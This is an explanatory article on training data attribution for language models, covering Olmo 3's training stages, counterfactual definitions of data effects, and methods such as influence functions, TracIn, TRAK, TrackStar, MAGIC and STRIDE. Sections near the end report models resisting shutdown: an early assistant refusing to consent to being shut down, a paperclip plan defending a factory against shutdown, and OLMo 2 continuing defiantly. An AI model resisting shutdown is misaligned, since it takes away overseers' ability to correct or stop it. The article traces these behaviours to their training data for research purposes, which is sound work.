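# Tracing a language model's dispositions and refusals to its training sources

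## What it means for training data to cause a disposition

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it has learned from data. In training, a model acquires habits as well as knowledge and skills. It may flatter its users, hedge its answers, lean one way on political questions, or refuse requests that mention weapons or medicine. These habits emerge from several rounds of training on web pages, example conversations, comparisons between answers and automatic scores, rather than from rules programmers write by hand. A developer who wants to change a habit often cannot tell which round produced it, let alone which text. Researchers address this problem through training data attribution, which means estimating how a model's behaviour would differ if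 its developers had removed, added or reweighted particular training data.

### The stages of training

Most companies that sell language models keep their training data secret. Training is easier to see in a fully open model, whose makers release the data and training code as well as the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is one of the best documented. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of each training stage for versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The post-training figures below are for the smaller version of Olmo 3 Think, which reasons in writing before it answers.

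Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token across about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which web pages make up 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6% and code about 7%. Millions of people wrote this text, and almost none of them intended to teach a machine how to behave.

The next stage, mid-training, is much shorter. It uses 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. They label about 58% of these tokens as synthetic, mostly text that other language models wrote or rewrote. The mix also includes instructions paired with answers, so the model is trained on some examples of assistant-like behaviour before the developers begin training it to be an assistant. A further 50 billion tokens then train it to handle long documents.

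Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.27 million prompts, each paired with a response to imitate. Some of the prompts came from real users. Other models generated the responses, with DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answering the chat and safety prompts. Roughly 90,000 of the prompts, or 4%, concern safety, so they are the natural place to look for examples of refusals. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the recipe for the earlier OLMo 2, in which only the assistant's tokens count towards the training objective. The model is therefore trained to produce the response, with the prompt as context.

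Preference training comes next. It uses 200,000 prompts with two answers each, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Human raters or a judging model often pick the preferred answer. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers instead took one answer from a strong model (Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights) and one from a weaker model in the same family (0.6 billion), and treated the strong model's answer as the preferred one.

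In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to about 105,000 prompts and receives a score for each. A program checks the mathematics, runs the code against test cases and verifies that the answer follows the instructions. For general chat, another language model grades the answer between 0 and 1. The model learns from scores on its own answers at this stage, so it may not have copied the resulting behaviour from any outside text.

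### Dispositions and refusals

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model responds across many prompts, such as flattery, caution or a political lean. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, whether or not declining was warranted. A single refusal is a poor guide to the model's tendency to refuse. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next, and a small change in wording can also change the result. To measure the tendency, a tester gives the model many prompts, several times each, and counts the refusals. If 800 of 1,000 responses are refusals, the refusal rate is 80%.

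Refusing a request is also different from producing a stock apology. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on refusal statements, on rationales alone, and on both together, using the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Models trained on rationales alone had lower rates than the other two groups, with either 256 or 2,048 safety examples. Tracing refusals to training data therefore means explaining a rate over a stated set of prompts, which can't be done by finding the document behind one sentence.

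Some refusals have little to do with training data. An operator's standing instructions can cause one, and so can a filter between the model and the user. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes training data, which shapes the model's weights, from the input a model receives in use, which does not change them.

### Resemblance, influence and origin

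Someone who asks where a model's answer came from may want to know which training texts resemble it, which ones changed the model's behaviour, or who produced the texts and how those texts reached the model. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between similarity to existing content, causal influence on the model, and a developer's use of the data in any capacity. All three are worth knowing, but errors arise when people treat evidence of resemblance as evidence of influence.

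Resemblance is the easiest to establish because it takes only a search through the training data. But a text may resemble an answer merely because both repeat a commonplace found in thousands of other documents, and Wührl and colleagues point out that an influential text may seem unrelated to the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves training examples the model represents as similar to its output. It labels the feature "similarity not causation" for this reason.

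Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods of scoring training documents in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and used each method to score 1,000 training documents for every combination of model and dataset. Some of the methods compare wording or meaning. Others compare gradients, the directions in which each document would push the model's weights. The rankings by gradient and the rankings by similarity of meaning had almost no correlation. The researchers also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same family, and across families only the pairing of wording with meaning exceeded 65%. The study shows that the methods are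 not interchangeable, but it does not show which ranking is right, because the researchers did not retrain any model with documents removed.

Olmo 3 may show the same gap. Its reinforcement learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category, though the chat prompts may include a few about safety. Yet during this stage the safety score of the small Think model rose from 67.7 to 70.7, while that of its counterpart Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without written reasoning, fell from 89.9 to 87.6. An investigator who looked only for training data resembling a refusal would overlook this stage.

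Hohensinner and colleagues describe data provenance as a record of where data came from and how it was processed. Such a record can show that a dataset was used at a given training stage without showing that it made any difference. A training example can also have several origins. A safety example used to train Olmo 3 Think traces back to the people who compiled the prompts, to DeepSeek R1, which wrote the response, and to whatever DeepSeek R1 had learned from.

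### The counterfactual sense of cause

To say that data caused a disposition is to make a claim about a model that usually does not exist: the one the developer would have got without those data. Write $D$ for the full training set, $S$ for the part under suspicion, and $R(D)$ for the refusal rate, on a fixed set of prompts, of a model trained on $D$. Then

$$\text{effect of } S = R(D) - R(D \setminus S),$$

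where $D \setminus S$ means everything in $D$ except $S$. A positive effect means that the data raised the rate. The same definition works for any disposition that a tester can score. *GUDA* (2026), which deals with image generators, adds a useful caution: "counterfactual" here has an operational meaning, a comparison between models trained with and without a group of data, and carries no theory of the causal machinery inside the model.

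The direct way to find the effect is to retrain and measure, but the result depends partly on chance because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with a small network, the effect of removing a single example was hidden by the variation between runs and showed up only as a slight shift in the average over many runs. $R$ therefore has to be an average over repeated trainings. The investigator must also decide whether to replace the removed source with other text or train on less text, because these are different comparisons.

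The effect also depends on how the developer uses the data. When Ettinger and colleagues continued supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from their preference data, the model's average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, but it rose to 72.9 when they instead used the same answers in preference training, paired with worse ones. These scores measure capability, not disposition, but a text's effect on disposition also depends on the training stage and method.

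$S$ can be as small as one training example or as large as a document, a source (a website, a purchased dataset, the outputs of a particular model) or a whole training stage. Removing a single example and retraining is called leave-one-out, an idea that *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces to statistical work from 1982. Measuring the effect of each of $n$ examples this way takes $n+1$ training runs, which would mean more than two million for Olmo 3's fine-tuning data alone. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs to test the removal of just 50 examples from a set of 1,024 short text sequences, with 50 random seeds. Because retraining takes so much compute, researchers use influence functions, formulas that approximate the effect of removal without retraining.

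Sources and stages are more practical units, and usually closer to what people want to know. Testing them is still expensive, because the earlier the data enter, the more of the training a developer must repeat. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. Pretraining and the other base stages took about 47 of those days. Asking what a model would do without any pretraining hardly makes sense, because there would be no model capable of refusing anything.

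### When two sources teach the same refusal

Removing parts of the training data one at a time has a deeper problem than the cost of retraining. Suppose a developer trains a model on a large body of text that includes two sources, A and B, each with many examples of declining questions about prescription drugs. The developer then retrains without A, without B, and without both, and measures the refusal rate on such questions each time, averaging over enough runs to cancel out chance.

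| Training data (invented example) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Everything, including A and B | 80% |
| Everything except A | 78% |
| Everything except B | 78% |
| Everything except A and B | 10% |

Applied to sources, leave-one-out assigns A and B 2 points each, although together they account for 70. The other 66 points appear in neither source's score because each source can teach the refusal almost unaided, so removing only one has little effect. Measuring each source's effect when added alone overcounts instead. From a starting rate of 10%, adding only A raises the rate by 68 points, and so does adding only B, for a total of 136.

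The question "Which source is responsible?" therefore can't be answered by naming one source, but more exact questions can be answered. Without A, the model would still refuse nearly as often. Either source alone could have produced most of the refusals, so the developer would have to remove both to get the rate down to 10%. A developer who tested only single removals could truthfully report that no source moves the rate by more than 2 points, and readers would wrongly conclude that the data hardly matter.

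One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. A adds 68 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is 35, and B's is the same. The shares now sum to 70. This splits the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a source, since no removal in the table changes the rate by 35 points. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove the general pattern in an idealised model where training examples fall into groups of perfect substitutes. If every group has at least two members, leave-one-out gives every example a score of zero, while the Shapley value divides each group's worth equally among its members. They conclude that an example's value depends on what else is present. This conclusion doesn't require perfect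 substitutes, which real texts never are.

This difficulty has been known since at least 2019, when *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* described clusters of examples where removing one would barely change a model but removing all of them would change it noticeably. Many practical methods still score examples separately and add up the scores, because they can then find the most influential group by sorting a list, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for how each pair of examples acts together. In all six of the paper's tests, the resulting estimates matched the effects of actually removing groups better than plain sums did, though the models were far smaller than those used in chatbots.

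Sources do not always overlap like this. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight Think model with and without its last two stages, preference training and reinforcement learning. The average benchmark score was 74.1 with both stages, 71.9 without preference training, 72.7 without reinforcement learning, and 70.1 without either. The separate losses of 2.2 and 1.4 points add up to 3.6, close to the 4.0 points lost without both stages. With one run per version, the 0.4-point difference could easily be noise.

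There is more reason to expect redundancy for refusals. Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning and preference data both draw on the same three collections of safety prompts. The developers took the fine-tuning safety prompts from an earlier project, Tülu 3, and a sample of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data makes up 1.1% of the mid-training mix, so the model may well have been trained on similar examples at three stages. This overlap does not prove that any one stage would have been enough to cause the refusals. To find out, the developers would have to retrain the model without the safety data at each stage, at each pair of stages and at all three. That would take seven retrainings, not counting repeats to average out chance.

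## Influence functions and other gradient-based estimates

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if a single training example counted for slightly more or less. It uses calculus on the existing model, which avoids retrainings like the seven that Olmo 3's safety data would need. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

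### Deriving the formula

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, all of them in one long list. For a training example $z$, the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with those weights predicts it. In a language model the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text, so a text it predicts well has a low loss. Training searches for the weights that make the average loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

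$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

The best weights, $\theta^*$, minimise $J(\theta)$. To make one example $z$ count slightly more, we add its loss again, multiplied by a small number $\epsilon$. The best weights then become $\theta^*(\epsilon)$, which minimise $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ adds a second copy of the example, and setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes it.

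At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero. With many weights there is a slope for each one, and the gradient, written $\nabla$, is the list of them. At the new best weights, therefore,

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

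Here $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The Hessian is a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight changes, so the table describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. The differentiation also produces a term for the curvature of $z$'s own loss. That term is multiplied by $\epsilon$, so it is zero when $\epsilon = 0$, but it matters in the example below.

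The example pulls the weights in the direction $-\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, and $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into a change in the weights. Koh and Liang describe $H^{-1}$ as measuring the resistance of the other training points. This resistance is strongest in directions where the loss curves steeply, so the same pull moves the weights much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

The last step goes from weights to behaviour. Let $f(\theta)$ be any number that measures what the model does and varies smoothly with its weights. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

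$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The symbol $\top$ marks a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive influence means giving the example more weight raises $f$. Removing the example should change $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$.

A refusal rate can't serve as $f$, because a count of refusals changes in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient. Investigators usually substitute the log-probability of one response, such as a refusal the model gave. The score then applies only to that response to that prompt, so studying a disposition requires averaging over many prompts and responses.

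### An example small enough to check

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, and we train it on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The best weight is the mean, 4. How far does it move if we remove the 10?

The slope of the loss for an example is $\theta-z$, which for the 10 is $4-10=-6$. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so $H=1$. The behaviour we measure is the estimate, so $\nabla f=1$. The influence of the 10 is $-1\times 1\times(-6)=6$, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 shifts the estimate by $-6/4=-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The true shift is $-2$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

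Here it is possible to solve for the whole path instead of only its starting slope. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 10, the estimate shifts by exactly

$$\frac{6\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

The influence function keeps the $6\epsilon$ and ignores the denominator, which comes from the vanished term, the curvature of the 10's own loss. At $\epsilon=-1/4$ the influence function gives $-1.5$, while the exact change is $-1.5$ divided by $3/4$, or $-2$. The 10 pulled the estimate upwards, but it also supplied a quarter of the total curvature, which limits how far the estimate moves. The formula still counts that quarter after the 10 is removed, so it underestimates the change.

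With a thousand numbers, the same error would be about a tenth of one percent. But the error grows with the share of the data an investigator removes. Adding the separate predictions for the 3 and the 10 gives a shift of $-1.25$, while removing both moves the mean from 4 to 1.5, a shift of $-2.5$. The formula is therefore most accurate for single examples and less accurate for whole sources and stages.

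The one-step Newton approximation, from statistics, corrects the prediction for removing a single example by dividing it by one minus that example's own share of the resistance. Here it gives exactly $-2$. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) builds on this approximation but drops the denominator because it made little difference in the paper's tests.

### Where a neural network breaks the assumptions

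The mean is an easy case because its loss has one lowest point, training reaches that point exactly, and the curvature never changes. Koh and Liang's derivation needs the first two properties, and large networks have neither. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and $H$ may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money and to avoid fitting the data too closely. Where they stop, the slopes are not zero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

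*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by changing both the matrix and the question. It replaces $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. Adding $\lambda I$ adds a little curvature in every direction, so the inverse always exists.

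The new formula addresses the more local question of how the finished model's behaviour would change if someone adjusted it to fit one example slightly better, with penalties for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving its weights. This adjustment is precisely defined even for a half-trained network, but it is not the same as training again from the start. Grosse and colleagues expect their estimates to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. The next section takes up the empirical question of how far the estimates agree with actual retraining.

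Training in stages causes a separate problem, because the derivation has a single objective $J$ but each stage of a chat model's training has its own. After fine-tuning, the model's weights no longer minimise the pretraining loss, so the condition behind the formula fails for every pretraining document. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) proposes a version for models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. Most other studies analyse only one stage.

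### Shrinking the Hessian

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, too many for any computer to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian by computing the product $H^{-1}\nabla f$ by successive approximation, once for each behaviour, and then taking one dot product per training example. In a large network, the approximation can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

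Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces the huge table with small ones. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block for each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has a trillion entries. But each weight links one input to one output, and its gradient is the input's activity multiplied by the slope at the output. If those two quantities vary independently, two tables of a million entries each can replace the block. One table describes how the inputs vary together, and the other describes how the output slopes do. Inverting these two tables is enough to invert the block.

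The independence assumption is only roughly true. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that the two tables define but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one. This adds another million numbers for the layer and makes the approximation more accurate. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the older iterative method on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC approximated the local adjustment about as well and was orders of magnitude faster when they studied several behaviours. Both methods did better than a plain dot product of gradients, which leaves out the Hessian.

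To save more computation, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the layers that process each token separately, not to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, the same restriction lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 on a model with fewer than two million weights.

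Even when the Hessian takes little compute, the formula needs a gradient for every training example under consideration. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself, and a naive search would repeat this for each behaviour. They tried two ways to reduce the computation. The first kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which biases the search towards texts that look similar to it. The second compressed the query gradients so that many fitted in memory together, then computed each training gradient once for all of them.

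### Following the training run

TracIn drops the Hessian altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from what happens in a single training step. When plain gradient descent trains on example $z$ at step $t$, it changes the weights by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size. For a small step, the loss on some other text $z'$ falls by about $\eta_t$ times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds this up over every step that used $z$:

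$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_t).$$

If training used one example at a time and we measured the exact change in the loss on $z'$ at each step, the scores of all the examples would add up to the total fall in that loss over training. This does not require the model to have reached a minimum.

In practice, developers process examples in large batches, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls the one-at-a-time assumption unrealistic. Developers also don't save the weights at every step, so Garima and colleagues use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. They assume that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints, with a constant step size. The checkpoint version therefore ignores the order of the examples within each interval. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage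 because another run would use a different order, but it also means the method can't detect effects that depend on that order.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only some checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the final one did. By the end of training, the loss had flattened and the gradients had become small. Someone who has only the finished model therefore lacks the more informative checkpoints.

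TracIn also measures something different from an influence function. In the earlier example of sources A and B, where removing either one hardly changes the refusal rate, TracIn can credit both because both lowered the loss on refusals during training. Garima and colleagues argue that this is better when a dataset contains near-copies. The scores suit someone who wants to know what the model learned from, but a developer who used them to predict the effect of deleting A would overestimate it.

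### Compressing the gradients

A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing the full gradient for each training example is impractical. Random projection makes storage possible by multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to a few thousand. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the dot products between gradients stay approximately the same.

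TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, has five steps. First, it treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights near their final values, which reduces the problem to logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with gradients as inputs. Second, it projects the gradients. Third, it applies the one-step Newton formula without its denominator. Fourth, it repeats the calculation for several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and averages the results to reduce chance differences between runs. Fifth, it sets small scores to zero. The linear approximation replaces the usual assumption about convergence, but having to train extra models is a serious obstacle for anyone studying pretraining. Park and colleagues note that checkpoints from one run can be used instead, which takes less computation.

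Projecting gradients into too few dimensions can hide an influential document among irrelevant ones. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), reducing $d$ dimensions to $k$ can shrink an influential example's score by a factor of about $k/d$, while unrelated examples' scores shrink by a factor of only about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ is one ten-thousandth of $d$, the influential example's score becomes 10,000 times smaller and the unrelated scores only 100 times smaller.

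Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used projection at the scale of pretraining in a method they named TrackStar. They searched all 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, used to train a model with 8 billion weights. For each passage, they divided each weight's gradient by its typical size, which the training software had already estimated. They then projected the result to 65,536 numbers, applied an approximate Hessian correction and scaled it to length 1. They could store these numbers and reuse them for every later question.

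The scaling stops passages with unusually large gradients from appearing at the top of every list, but it also discards the gradients' size, so a TrackStar score can rank passages but no longer estimates how much the behaviour would change without one. The correction also gives less weight to features that all the test questions share, such as their template. These refinements mattered at scale. When Chang and colleagues reran TRAK on a fact-finding test, it scored 0.401 with 300 distractors per question and 0.001 with 19.6 million candidate sentences, where 1 would mean that a correct sentence always came first.

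TrackStar's results also support the distinction between resemblance and influence. An ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a given fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact after one more training step on them. Many of those passages didn't state the fact, and instead reinforced common names or typical answers to that kind of question. As models grew and trained on more text, the passages that influenced them were more likely to state the fact.

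### Differentiating the whole run

Unrolling comes closest to retraining. Give each training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and write each training step as a calculation that turns the current model weights into the next ones:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\sum_{i\in B_t}w_i\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of examples at step $t$. The final model is the result of thousands of these calculations, one after another. Working backwards through them with the chain rule gives the rate at which any measured behaviour changes with each $w_i$. This includes knock-on effects that TracIn leaves out: a change at one step alters the starting point of all the later ones, which may amplify or undo it.

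*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, without assuming convergence, and fully accounts for the order of the examples, but it has to save and recompute intermediate states of the run. For a run of $N$ steps, the original algorithm needs computation proportional to $N\log N$. Quirke and colleagues reduce this to $N$, but their method must store about $\sqrt N$ states. SOURCE is an approximation that needs fewer computing resources. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. In fine-tuning experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, MAGIC predicted the results of retraining far better than SOURCE, EK-FAC or TrackStar.

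Even an exact derivative describes only one run, with one random seed and one order of examples, while the effect defined in the previous section is an average over many. It is also still only a slope. In the example of the four numbers, unrolling a run that had converged would give the same $-1.5$. The chain rule can in principle be applied through fine-tuning and back into pretraining, but the investigator would need to reproduce both stages in full.

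### Shutdown, paperclips and role-play in 2023

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Several of their queries came from conversations in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant had behaved oddly. In one, a user asked the assistant whether it consented to being shut down, and it said no, because it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers looked for pretraining text that had made this reply more likely.

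For the 52-billion-weight model, the top result was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. The second was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, face to face with a snake. The top result of a separate search, limited to texts that shared keywords with the query, was a monologue about chronic illness in which the parts of a body argue with each other. These texts all concern a struggle to go on living, though they share few words with the assistant's reply. The results for the smallest model included a passage on Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and another on an Israeli coalition government. They shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated to it.

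Another user had asked for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and told the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent. The assistant's plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. For the largest model, almost all of the most influential texts were articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and many discussed a well-known thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences. For the smallest model, one of the most influential texts was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

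Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text at an abstract level. They found no near-identical sentences that it could have copied, and no sign of sophisticated planning. The evidence fits this reading, but the lists of influential texts look more relevant than the raw rankings because the researchers usually passed over texts whose influence came from only a handful of tokens. These texts often seemed irrelevant, and the researchers did not know whether their influence was an error or a real effect.

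No single text had much influence. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means one more copy of the text would make the reply about 10% more likely. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Deleting the scene with Hal would almost certainly not have changed the assistant's reply.

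Surprisingly, texts scored highly only when the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. For a query about the first president of an invented republic, a sentence that gave the president's name before the office scored much lower than one that gave the office first. If the same holds for refusals, a news report that mentions an assistant's refusal before describing the request would score low, however much the model had learned from it. Grosse and colleagues caution that the pattern may come from influence functions rather than from training.

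The main limitation for tracing refusals is that the study covered only pretraining. The replies came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, but the researchers computed influence on smaller models that had not been fine-tuned. They say their results concern how a reply came to be among those available at the start of fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant chose it; a refusal may depend mostly on that choice.

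### New methods in 2026

Much of the recent work makes existing methods easier to run. Quirke and colleagues released the software library Bergson in June 2026. It includes EK-FAC and the first public versions of TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. On one machine with eight processors, it ran EK-FAC on a model with 14 billion weights and plain gradient products on a model with 72 billion. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents another library for models of this scale. Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method closest to full unrolling that fits their budget.

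Bergson can also trace a disposition, even though a disposition has no gradient of its own. The user writes prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour, samples several responses to each, and has a second language model, the judge, score how strongly each response shows it. The library then combines the gradients of the responses according to their scores and uses the result in place of $\nabla f$. An investigator can therefore look for the data that made a model more flattering or more evasive without first choosing one flattering or evasive sentence. The result depends on the judge's accuracy, because anything it mistakes for flattery becomes part of the behaviour under study.

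Influence functions can also be applied to a model's internal components. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied EK-FAC to individual attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier text. They studied heads that continue repeated patterns, in models with 14 million to 160 million weights. The most influential training data were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. Leaving out a small share of these data, at most 10% of the total, delayed the appearance of the heads, but they eventually developed to about the same strength. High influence here meant that the data sped up the development of heads that the rest of the corpus would have produced anyway.

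*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of training examples without using gradients with respect to the model's weights. The method divides the training data into overlapping subsets and, leaving the model unchanged, fits a small correction for each subset. The correction uses the model's internal activations to adjust its predictions as though the model had trained further on that subset. For a new query, the method applies each correction in turn and records how much the prediction changes. It then works out which individual examples best account for the changes, much as a laboratory can find a few infected people by testing pooled blood samples. At the largest scale, it used 1,000 subsets to score about 11.4 million examples.

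Pooling works only if the effects of examples add up and few examples matter for any one query. The case of sources A and B breaks the first condition, and Grosse and colleagues measured influence spread over a great many texts, which casts doubt on the second. Dagli and colleagues also fit the corrections without retraining any models, so they assume that a correction matches real training on the subset. The method is fast, taking 9.9 hours for a model with 1.38 billion weights, against an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA, which uses projected gradients. On pretraining data, the method also agreed with retraining somewhat better than its competitors did.

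In one example, Dagli and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 the beginning of a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, and the model continued defiantly. The text that STRIDE ranked as most influential was legal advice for federal contractors about a US government shutdown. They present this text as the source of the defiance, but the link may be only the word "shutdown", the kind of overlap that dominated the results for the smallest model in the 2023 study. Only retraining the model without the text would show whether it caused the defiance.

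Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, take a text that the model has generated and train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then measure the loss on each training example under both copies and count the examples whose loss differs most as the most influential. The influence formula gives some justification for training on the generated text and measuring the loss on the training examples, rather than the reverse. When $f$ is the loss on a text, swapping that text with the training example leaves the score unchanged, because the Hessian is symmetric. The method needs no gradients for the training examples, only a prediction from each copy, but it has to go through the data again for every query. It ignores the sign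 of the difference, so it can't separate examples that encourage a behaviour from those that discourage it.

Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on two GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts. The literary test is closer to the problem of dispositions, because style, like caution or flattery, runs through a whole response. To score each method, they trained the model for one more step on the examples that method had selected and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. With 20 examples, the change was 471% for their method and 259% for the best alternative, which matched texts by meaning. With one example, the alternative did better, which fits the idea that a style comes from many texts together. However, the models were tiny, and the researchers checked the method against full retraining on only four generated texts.

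Reinforcement learning remains the largest gap. Dagli and colleagues leave it as an open problem, and the other methods fit it poorly because their formulas assume a fixed set of training examples whose weights can be varied. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so changing the earlier data would also change those answers.

### What an investigator needs

| Method | Access | Main assumptions |
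|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final weights, training data | One training stage; weights at a minimum, or a local adjustment in place of retraining |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints, step sizes, training data | Small steps of plain gradient descent; each example used once between checkpoints |
| TRAK | Training data, plus several trained models or checkpoints | Output close to a straight-line function of the weights |
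| TrackStar | Final weights, training data, the optimiser's gradient statistics | As for influence functions, with the size of each gradient discarded |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, training data | Constant curvature and gradients within each segment |
| MAGIC | Control of the training run, with its data and order | None about convergence; the result holds for one run |
| STRIDE | Final weights, training data | Effects add up; few examples matter for each query |
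| Bidirectional optimisation | Final weights, training data | Influence is the same in both directions |

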